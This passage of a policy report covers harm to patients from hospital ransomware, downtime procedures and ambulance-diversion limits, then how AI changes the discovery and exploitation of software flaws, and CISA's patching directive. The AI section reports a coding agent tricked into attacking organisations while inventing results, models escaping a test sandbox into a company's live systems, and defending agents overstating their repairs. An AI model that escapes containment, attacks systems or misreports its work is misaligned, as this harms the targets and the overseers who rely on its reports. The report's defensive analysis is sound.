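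The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the relative increase could be anywhere from 11% to 57%. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate falls slightly to 1.15 points and its interval just includes zero.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports the resulting toll as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, about one a month. Those totals imply about 5,400 patients, which gives a confidence interval of about 20 to 120 deaths. The count excludes patients with other insurance. When the findings first appeared, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital remained very unlikely, but that an attack made it more likely.

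The working paper found no increase in deaths within 30 days, although its in-hospital estimates were already positive. If an attack kills people who would otherwise have lived, both measures should rise. The 30-day figure may be too noisy to show an effect of this size. Slow paperwork may also have kept some dying patients in hospital when they would normally have gone home or to a hospice, so that the attack changed only where they died. A clinician on an online forum described needing six hours to move a patient to comfort care. Such delays can't easily explain the whole effect, but they are the best reason to treat the 34–38% figure as uncertain.

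Two other findings support a real effect. In the working paper, the increase was larger after attacks that news reports linked to ambulance diversion or delayed care. In the published paper, according to Straw and colleagues, the increase was larger among intensive care patients, who depend most on computers.

A short attack may do much less harm. The WannaCry ransomware hit English hospitals in May 2017, and its spread was stopped in less than a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals. Dameff and colleagues note that the study found no difference in deaths.

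Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among Medicare patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. This is probably compatible with the San Diego cardiac arrest results, because San Diego's hospitals faced a much larger surge. The average attacked hospital handled 7.9% of its region's admissions, according to McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, and the working paper found that attacked hospitals lost about 26% of their ambulance arrivals. If ambulance arrivals are spread across hospitals in the same proportions as admissions, the other hospitals in a typical region would get only about 2% more. San Diego's two hospitals got 35% more. The Medicare comparison also left out people still on their way to hospital, who had the worst results in San Diego.

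### Düsseldorf, Alabama and London

Individual deaths that news reports have blamed on cyberattacks are weaker evidence than the statistics. The best-known case followed an attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, on 10 September 2020. The hospital closed its emergency department to ambulances, so a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, went to Wuppertal instead. The detour delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died soon afterwards (Teichmann, *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken*, 2025).

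Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation. Hackett's (2020) headline, *Ransomware attack on a hospital may be first ever to cause a death*, was fairly careful, but other outlets treated the link as established. Two months later, Fortune (2020) reported that Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, had concluded that "the delay was of no relevance to the final outcome."

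Teichmann gives a slightly different reason for closing the case, that prosecutors couldn't prove the causal link with the certainty required. That would leave open the possibility that the delay mattered. Hartmann's statement goes further, and it is better evidence because it comes from the prosecutor. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* (Avery, Baker and colleagues, 2025) still wrongly lists the Düsseldorf case among the first documented deaths from a cyberattack.

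Avery and colleagues also describe a 2019 attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. A mother's lawsuit alleged that staff couldn't see the fetal heartbeat readings that would have led the doctor to perform a caesarean section. Her baby was born with severe brain damage and died nine months later. In her account, the link between the attack and the death is much more direct than in Düsseldorf, because the missing readings were the ones that would have warned staff. Straw and colleagues report that the case has since been settled, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused the death.

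In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory services for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues, citing other sources in their introduction, report 170 cases of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. "Harm" can mean anything from a postponed operation to a lasting injury, so the total is a poor guide to severity. The death is probably the strongest single case so far, but it does not show that the patient would have lived if the laboratory had been working.

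Proving that an attack harmed a patient is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Under German law, Teichmann explains, a negligence case requires proof that someone breached a duty and that proper conduct would have prevented the harm. The first patients to suffer from a delay are usually those who were most likely to die anyway.

If the death rate rises from 3.7% to 5.0%, as in the Medicare figures, the attack accounts for about a quarter of the deaths among those patients. The odds are roughly three to one that any given patient who died would have died without the attack. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that an attack killed people, but no court could identify one of them, even under the civil standard of "more likely than not".

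The records are also least reliable during an attack, because it disables the computers that staff normally use to report mistakes. Some staff wrote online that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared losing their jobs. Fewer incident reports during an attack therefore wouldn't be evidence of safer care.

### Medicines, tests, scans and handovers on paper

Downtime procedures are the hospital's version of paper dispatch, but a hospital has to replace many more systems at once. The table lists the usual substitutes, though the details vary.

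| Task | Usual substitute | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Handwritten charts, started from a printout or a read-only copy of each patient's list | A missing allergy, a miscopied dose, no automatic warning |
| Laboratory tests | A paper form travels with the sample; staff phone or carry the result back | Wrong name on the sample, a late result, a result sent to the wrong ward |
| Imaging | A radiologist reads the scan at the machine and writes a short report | No earlier scans to compare, findings that never reach the treating doctor |
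| Handovers | A paper summary and a conversation between the two teams | A task or test that nobody writes down |

Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and usual dose. On paper, staff have to remember to do this. Straw and colleagues cite a report from New Zealand that wards were unlikely to catch an allergy missed at admission. In some attacks on cloud-based chemotherapy systems, clinicians had to reconstruct patients' doses from memory. Intensive care is especially exposed because its software often calculates and adjusts doses.

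Laboratory machines may keep working when their link to the wards fails. One worker described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test used to diagnose heart attacks. During another attack, laboratory staff found more samples with the wrong name or case number. Having a second person read out the name and number would catch many of these errors, but it adds time to every sample, and the busiest departments are the most likely to skip it.

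The greatest loss in imaging is often the old scans. Surgeons have reported operating on the spine without access to the patient's images, which risks operating at the wrong level. Trauma teams have reported missing injuries because they couldn't easily review the images. The worst failure is a correct reading that nobody acts on, which radiologists avoid by phoning urgent findings to a named doctor and having the doctor read them back.

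Information can be lost whenever an ambulance crew hands a patient over to the emergency team, a patient moves to a ward or a shift changes. Junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems struggled most with paper. Fire and ambulance officials in the Georgia Tech interviews worried about the same loss of skill.

Hospital phones, pagers and electronic door locks often run on the same network as patient records, so one attack can leave staff unable to read a record or contact a colleague to ask about it. On some wards, nurses gave patients bells and whistles to call for help. A few staff posted online that patients had died while nobody could reach a doctor.

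More than half of the evidence in the review comes from unverified Reddit posts. Straw and colleagues drew 184 harms from those posts and 132 from published studies. The list is useful for finding where things go wrong, but not for estimating how often. The few measured results are less dramatic. At one hospital, for example, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% after it.

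Disrupted cancer care can cause slower harm, which the emergency figures from San Diego would not include. After one attack, visits for drug infusions fell by 63% at first. Radiotherapy is given as a planned series of doses, and tumour cells can grow back during a gap. Doctors feared this for five patients during the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Any effect on survival would be detectable only years later, and only if researchers looked for it.

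Most of the substitutes in the table depend on something staff prepared before the attack. The most valuable preparation is probably a recent copy of every patient's medicines, allergies and latest results, kept on a computer that is isolated from the main network and has its own printer. A hospital also needs pre-printed forms, spare phones or radios that don't use its network, and staff who have already worked a shift using these substitutes.

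There is little evidence on which of these preparations helps most. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) announces a US$2.4 million project, led by Neprash at the University of Minnesota, that will survey doctors at attacked hospitals to find out. The project focuses on rural hospitals and those that serve mainly poorer patients, which have the least money to prepare.

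### How many hospitals can turn ambulances away?

Diverting ambulances makes a hospital safer for the patients already inside it but makes neighbouring hospitals busier, and when those fill up they can ask for diversion too. In San Diego, the median daily total of diversion hours across all the county's hospitals rose from 27 before the attack to 47 during it, or from about one hospital closed to ambulances around the clock to about two. Closing all four Scripps hospitals continuously would have added 96 hours a day, so either they reopened to ambulances for part of the time or the county's total left out some of their closures.

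A rough limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a region has *n* hospitals of equal size, and each can take a fraction *h* more ambulances than usual before it has to close as well. If *k* hospitals close, each of the others receives *n*/(*n* − *k*) times its normal number. The region copes as long as

*k* ≤ *nh*/(1 + *h*)

If ten hospitals each receive 60 ambulances a day and can manage 80, *h* is one third. If two close, the other eight get 75 each. If three close, the other seven get about 86 each, which is over their limit. Once one of the seven diverts its ambulances, the remaining six get 100 each, and within hours every hospital has a good reason to close. This region can lose two hospitals without overloading the rest, and any region with the same *h* can lose up to a quarter of its hospitals.

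The one-third figure is a guess, but San Diego gives it some support. The two university hospitals took about a third more ambulances for a month and stayed open, but waits grew longer and more people left without being seen. The hospitals may have been near their limit. The county's two other large hospital groups together handle 37% of its hospital stays. If ransomware had also closed one with half of that share, the remaining hospitals would have needed to take about 77% more patients than usual.

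Smaller regions are less able to absorb a hospital closure. With the same spare capacity, a region needs four equal hospitals for one to close safely, and rural areas often have only one. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals than for urban ones. A neighbouring call centre can take over calls remotely, but patients still have to travel to a hospital bed.

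Longer journeys also leave fewer ambulances free. If a job normally takes an hour and diversion adds 20 minutes, 30 ambulances can do only the work of about 22. Callers would wait longer for an ambulance even if they lived nowhere near the attacked hospital.

Counting open emergency departments can also be misleading, because a region might have ten open and only one able to remove a clot from the brain. Planners therefore need separate limits for stroke and trauma care. All four Scripps hospitals were stroke centres, and one was also a top-level trauma centre. McGlave and colleagues found that 24% of attacked hospitals were top-tier trauma centres, compared with 13% of the others.

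Hospital closures can share a cause, just as dispatch failures can. In the Medicare study, one attack hit 22 hospitals, and the attack on Synnovis disrupted blood tests at several London hospitals. If exploits took less work to develop, it would be easier to attack two hospital groups in the same week, and a plan that assumes only one group is hit at a time would then fail.

Dameff and colleagues want regions to plan for cyberattacks as they do for natural disasters, with joint drills, quick transfers of urgent patients and, in a long outage, fewer planned surgeries. San Diego reviewed each hospital's ambulance diversion every two hours but exempted hospitals that declared an internal disaster. That exemption is reasonable for a fire but less so for a month-long outage, because staff can safely treat many patients with simple problems using paper records.

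A better rule would let an attacked hospital turn away patients with strokes, heart attacks and major trauma but require it to keep accepting those with broken wrists, and to resume each service as its scanners and laboratory start working again. Someone outside the hospitals, such as the county's ambulance authority, needs the power to refuse a diversion request once the limit is reached. From then on, ambulances would go to each open hospital in turn, including the crowded ones, because a long wait inside a hospital is usually safer than a longer drive to another.

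## How AI is changing the discovery and use of software flaws

A ransomware attack like those on San Diego's hospitals and Bucks County's dispatch software usually takes five steps. The attackers find a flaw in some software, build an exploit for it, reach a system that still has the flaw, spread through the victim's network, and disrupt something the victim can't do without. A stolen password lets them skip the first two. By late 2026 AI had made all five steps easier, some much more than others, and defenders can use most of the same tools.

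### Finding flaws and building exploits

People who hunt for software flaws have long used tools that feed random input to a program until it crashes, and then analyzed the crashes by hand. A language model can now do much of that manual work. It reads the code, looks for places where a mistake might be, writes and runs a test, and tries again, on many programs at once.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the best-documented results, which come from the Firefox browser. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Its stronger Mythos Preview model later found 271 for a single Firefox release, 180 of them high severity. The figure of 271 is more reliable because it comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix the flaws.

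Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had produced about 23,000 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a half-year report from the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) could match only 126 of them to published flaws and concludes that the danger is overhyped. That conclusion may be too harsh, because researchers usually withhold details until the software's maker has a fix, and makers are short of people to write fixes.

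Turning a flaw into a working exploit also takes much more work. Many crashes give an attacker nothing useful, and an attack that works on a test machine may fail on a real one. Pesoli and colleagues cite exploit prices as evidence of this difficulty. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working attack on an iPhone, because buyers pay for attacks that work reliably and go unnoticed. Easily produced guesses about where a flaw might be don't lower that price much.

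AI is also getting better at this step. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a July 2026 test by the British and American governments' AI evaluation institutes, which used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable closed models, which outsiders can use only through the maker's service, exploited about 20 of the 41 flaws to make V8 run code of their choosing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did this with none of them.

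Attackers can get an exploit more easily by waiting for a patch than by finding a new flaw. Comparing a program before and after a patch shows where the flaw was, and AI speeds up the comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers suggest attackers may find it more efficient to work from patches and published descriptions than to look for new flaws.

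Much of what people publish as exploits doesn't work, though. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for famous flaws, and that the usual reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no exploit.

### Reaching the target, spreading and disrupting

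*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), advisory AA26-231A from five US agencies, describes attackers using AI to reach industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and similar equipment. The attackers use online scanning services to find internet-connected controllers, pick out those with old software or default passwords, and run AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They say AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts.

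The agencies list energy and water among the most targeted sectors, but not emergency services or health care. An attack on energy or water systems could still cut off a call centre's mains power or a hospital's water. The agencies recommend ordinary defences, such as taking controllers off the internet, installing patches and setting proper passwords.

AI also helps attackers get in without exploiting a software flaw. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) expects more convincing phishing (messages that trick people into giving up a password) and more calls to help desks from attackers impersonating staff. Koch adds that an automated campaign can hit small organisations that nobody would have chosen as targets.

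Official evaluations have measured how well AI models can carry out the next step, spreading through a network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. No public model finished the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. In the July tests, the strongest closed models finished a 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 finished it in one attempt out of ten.

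These networks were weakly defended, and the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from them. The British centre also found that current models produce a lot of conspicuous activity on a network and are fairly easy to detect, but this helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

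In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work and broke into a few, but it also invented results, so people had to check its claims. In June 2026, according to the consultancy Ankura, an intruder with a stolen login used an apparently AI-written script to map a company's network.

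In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models with reduced safeguards when the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and reach the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about AI "going rogue", because people had disabled the safeguards and failed to seal off the test. Their objection is fair, but the models did complete several steps of an intrusion against a real company.

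AI has probably changed the last step, disruption, the least, because it was already relatively easy. Anyone who controls a network can encrypt its files, and at Optus a single locked gateway was enough to stop emergency calls. Here AI mainly saves attackers time. An agent can read an organisation's internal documents and work out which server matters, which leaves defenders less time to notice the intruder.

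### How many flaws attackers use

The public catalogue of known software flaws, which gives each flaw a CVE number, passed 100,000 entries for 2026 in mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI is behind most of the increase.

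The rise also got steeper during the year. Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, listed 57,883 flaws for the first eight months. If the tallies are comparable, about 16,000 a month have appeared since then. Some of the growth is unrelated to AI, because the catalogue's managers now let more organisations assign identification numbers to flaws.

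Garrity calculated VulnCheck's often-quoted figure that attackers use about 1.4% of flaws by dividing the 495 flaws VulnCheck first listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number published in the same months. Many of the 495 were older flaws, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers will use only 1.4% of this year's. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen because publication has grown much faster than exploitation, by 45% against 10% over the previous half-year. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate the ratio, which seems wise, because a hospital technician needs to know how many exploited flaws there are, and that number has risen.

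Whether attackers are also getting faster depends on the measure. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, but the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Google counts only flaws published and exploited in the same year. It found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's in August, so a summer increase may explain part of the difference.

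Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws has not caused a surge in attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the flaws attackers discover themselves, because those they find with AI aren't identified as such.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the standard source on breaches, covers more than 22,000 cases. Excluding accidents and insider misuse, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with a stolen password, down from 22%.

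| Share of breaches by starting point | Exploited flaw | Phishing | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Public administration | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Health care | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 26% | 9% | 13% |

Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the strongest models came out. Its researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with patches than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Cyber Florida's *Situational Awareness Bulletin #11-2026* (2026) calls AI the main cause and says that the time between publication and attack has shrunk "from months to hours". That is true of some flaws, but a median of 80 days is too long for it to be true in general. Verizon counts an attack as a breach only if data got out, so its figures would leave out an attack that only stopped a dispatch centre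 from working.

### Attack against repair on unpublished flaws

If AI can both break and repair software, it matters which it does better. Tests on published flaws can mislead because a model may have seen the answer in its training data. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues used five software environments with no public description of the flaw or its fix. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, some still unpatched. For the fifth, they built a variant of a communication protocol.

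In each environment, AI agents had three hours per task to either exploit a flaw or repair it. The researchers wrote programs to score the results from 0 to 1 instead of using another AI model. A repair also had to leave the software working. The table gives the average scores across seven AI systems.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
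| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The systems did better at repair in two environments and at attack in three. The researchers warn against treating the gap as a measure of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because the two tasks have different criteria for success and they chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. Even so, no system earned any credit for a repair in two environments, which is a bad sign for defenders.

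Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23, and Kimi K3 scored 0.52 and 0.13. Kimi K3's attack score is the most worrying because the model can be downloaded, so an attacker can run it privately and no company can cut off access. Kimi K3 failed against Chrome's V8 in July, but V8 is among the most heavily tested software in the world, unlike a county's dispatch software.

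Two of three systems also triggered more of 209 published memory flaws than they repaired. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 and repaired 178, while GPT-5.3-Codex triggered 161 and repaired 175. Repair was clearly more successful than triggering in a separate set of cryptography tasks, so the kind of flaw also matters.

The researchers also tested whether other exploits still worked after a defending agent had stopped the original one. At least one did in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%. Some of those tests ran before the agent had finished its work, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

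In a harsher experiment, the attacking agent could read each repair before attacking it, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. Wins included rounds where the repair broke the software, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely, so the result doesn't mean that attackers got past 115 good patches. The defending agents also judged their own work poorly. Of the 12 repairs in the five environments that agents reported as complete and that had a known score, nine fell short of full marks. A supplier that uses AI to write a patch should therefore test it against other exploits before releasing it.

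### The case that attackers gain most

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. The question is easier to answer for one kind of organisation at a time.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40% used a second login check. With so many easy targets, damaging attacks should be far more common than they are. Murphy and Stone argue that this is because skilled attackers are scarce and spend their time on profitable targets.

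A rough calculation shows how AI could change that. If 2% of attempts succeed and 31% of victims pay (the share in Verizon's data), each attempt earns 0.62% of the ransom on average. An attempt that takes a skilled person 20 hours at $50 an hour costs $1,000, so the attacker breaks even at a ransom of about $161,000. If an AI agent makes the attempt for £65, or roughly $90, the break-even ransom drops to about $14,500. The median ransom paid in Verizon's data was $139,875, so in this example attacking a typical victim would lose a little money using a skilled person but be very profitable using an AI agent.

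The 2% and the $50 are guesses, and criminals have other costs, such as moving the money and avoiding arrest. But any large fall in the cost of an attempt makes smaller victims worth attacking. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people attack and removes the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers.

Criminals' fear of provoking governments may not be enough to protect hospitals and emergency lines. Murphy and Stone argue that restraint gets harder to maintain as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. The group behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages. The record on hospitals also supports their argument. The American Hospital Association cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector.

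### The case that defenders gain most

The opposing case is that the defences against many break-ins are already known and don't depend on who finds new flaws faster. More than three-quarters of the flaws that VulnCheck listed as newly exploited in early 2026 showed no sign of exploitation until after they were published. Other attackers get in with stolen passwords or by fooling staff.

Verizon found that the typical attacker group used or researched AI for 15 known attack techniques, and that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware used uncommon techniques. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but doesn't yet give them access where basic security is sound.

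Before AI, only rich companies could afford to have experts search their code for flaws. Pesoli and colleagues argue that far more defenders can now do so. Software makers also have the source code and can repair a flaw for every customer at once, while an attacker has to break into each customer's system separately. Attackers can't use any of the 271 flaws fixed in the Firefox release against an up-to-date browser, whether or not they would ever have found them. For these reasons, Garrity expects access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers for now.

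The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. Murphy and Stone summarize an earlier model by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) in which the advantage depends instead on how much both sides search for flaws. More searching helps the attacker when both sides search little, and the defender when both search a lot.

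In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share *x* of them. Attackers then know of, on average, 100*x*(1 − *x*) flaws that defenders have missed. That number is 9 if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds 90%. By this measure, the program is as safe when both sides have found nearly all its flaws as when they have found few.

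This assumes that customers install every repair. If they have installed only half, attackers can use 100*x*(1 − *x*/2) flaws. At 10% that is 9.5, barely more than before, but at 90% it is 49.5, more than five times as many. Late patching did an organisation little harm while few people were looking for flaws, but it does much more once many are. The real number is probably higher, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. Both camps can therefore be right, since AI helps organisations that install repairs promptly and hurts those that don't.

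### A small call centre and a rural hospital

Five-person call centres and rural hospitals don't write their own software, so the contest between exploit and repair that Heldt and colleagues describe takes place at their suppliers. The call centre or hospital benefits only when a supplier searches its code and sends a patch, and someone local installs it. Sophos, a security company, describes a "security poverty line" below which an organisation can't be secured effectively, and says organisations fall below it when they have too little money, expertise, capability or influence over suppliers. A small call centre or rural hospital could easily be short of all four.

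The call centre may have only a few flaws to fix urgently. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in half a year, or about 19 a week. If one in 20 affects a product the centre uses, that is about one a week, which a part-time technician could handle with help from the county. A third of the 495 were in software that runs websites, and devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, were also frequent targets. The county's website or remote-access equipment is therefore more likely to be the weak point than the dispatch program. Putting dispatch on a separate network would limit the damage.

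The dispatch program itself is a concern. It has few users, so few researchers have ever examined it, and until now few attackers have had a reason to. An AI agent makes it practical to search the program for flaws. The centre is also unlikely to have anyone watching its network at night, when an AI intruder's conspicuous activity would be easiest to spot.

An AI defence tool helps a small centre less than a large one because, according to an essay in Lawfare, the gains from such tools grow with an organisation's size and the amount of data it has. AI mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker, a point that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes about unreliable AI in general. An agent that fails to break in can try again, but a filter that wrongly blocks emergency traffic cuts off callers, as the Massachusetts firewall did in 2024. Garrity also counted 28 exploited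 flaws in AI products in early 2026, so the tool itself may give attackers a new way in.

A rural hospital has more to gain from ordinary precautions. In Verizon's health care figures, phishing and stolen passwords together start 25% of breaches, compared with 20% for exploited flaws. A second login check that phishing can't defeat blocks many phishing and stolen-password attacks, however good AI becomes at finding flaws.

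But the hospital is also the more tempting target. It holds medical and billing records, and there may be no nearby hospital to take its patients, so it is under more pressure to pay a ransom than a county call centre, which can move its dispatchers or work on paper. It also depends on outside companies, and 32% of health care breaches involved a third party. Its scanners and laboratory analysers may run old software that only the manufacturer can update. Cyber Florida notes that federal security grants are shrinking.

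Murphy and Stone's position therefore seems the better guide for both over the next few years, and more so for the hospital, though the evidence so far is mixed. Exploited flaws started 26% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 31% overall, and none of the counts separates AI-assisted attacks by the size of the victim. If Murphy and Stone are right, later editions of Verizon's report should show the share of breaches started by exploited flaws rising faster among small organisations than among large ones.

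## The three-day patching rule and the risks of fast updates

Late patching does more harm as more people search for flaws, so governments have started to shorten patching deadlines. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which orders federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days instead of weeks. CISA shortened the deadline because AI may help attackers exploit a flaw sooner after its patch comes out.

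### The four tests

Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control, or only partial control?

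CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, and the machine's owner has to answer the first. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the CERT/CC software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to five groups.

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to three or four tests (total control counts as yes) | 3 days |
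| In the catalogue, but yes to no more than two tests | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, exposed, and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, and either exposed only or automatable on an unexposed machine | 60 days |
| Not in the catalogue, not exposed and not automatable | Next major upgrade |

Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, confirmed in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that meeting three of the four tests is enough, although news reports mostly gave the example of a flaw that meets all four.

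If a flaw in the three-day group is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended timetable. Within two hours of the listing, staff identify the affected machines and set up communications outside the suspect network. Within a day they copy the machines' memory, which a restart would erase, and then patch. They spend the second day looking for traces of an intruder and finish a report by the end of the third. These are calendar days, according to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*, so a flaw listed on Friday evening is due on Monday evening. A county with one part-time technician couldn't meet that timetable.

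Opinions differ on how often the three-day limit will apply. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet. Both could be right, since 1% of 10,000 open flaws is still 100 urgent repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median repair took 43 days.

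### Who has to comply and who feels it anyway

The directive binds federal civilian agencies, including Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, but not county call centres or state and private hospitals. CISA strongly encouraged state and local governments and critical infrastructure owners to adopt the same rules, but it cannot require them to.

The deadline still affects them through their suppliers. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make its own new repair rules compulsory in June 2027. FedRAMP (2026) brought that forward to 7 December 2026, the day the directive's deadlines start to apply to agencies. Suppliers that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. A hospital that uses one of these services should therefore get faster repairs and more frequent changes to software it depends on.

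Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that insurers may also use the federal deadline as a benchmark, although it doesn't bind them. A hospital that takes a month to patch could then pay more for cover. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may misread them as a schedule for every organisation.

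Attackers may also turn to organisations that the directive doesn't cover. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on 27 October that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. County websites use PHP too, but counties had no deadline. If federal agencies fix a flaw in days and everyone else takes weeks, most of the systems still vulnerable to an automated attack will be outside the federal government.

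### Repair as a queue

Whether a hospital could meet such a deadline depends on how much repair work is already waiting. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repair as a queue. Flaws arrive at a rate *a*, and staff can fix them at a rate of at most *μ*. While work is waiting, the backlog changes at a rate of *a* − *μ*, so it stays under control only if flaws arrive, on average, more slowly than staff can fix them.

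Suppose a hospital can fix 50 flaws a month and receives 40 new ones. It would fall behind if arrivals rose by just over 25%. The number of publicly recorded flaws roughly doubled in 2026. If the hospital's arrivals doubled too, it would receive 80 a month and its backlog would grow by 30 a month, reaching 360 after a year. If staff fixed flaws strictly in order of arrival, a flaw that arrived then would wait about seven months.

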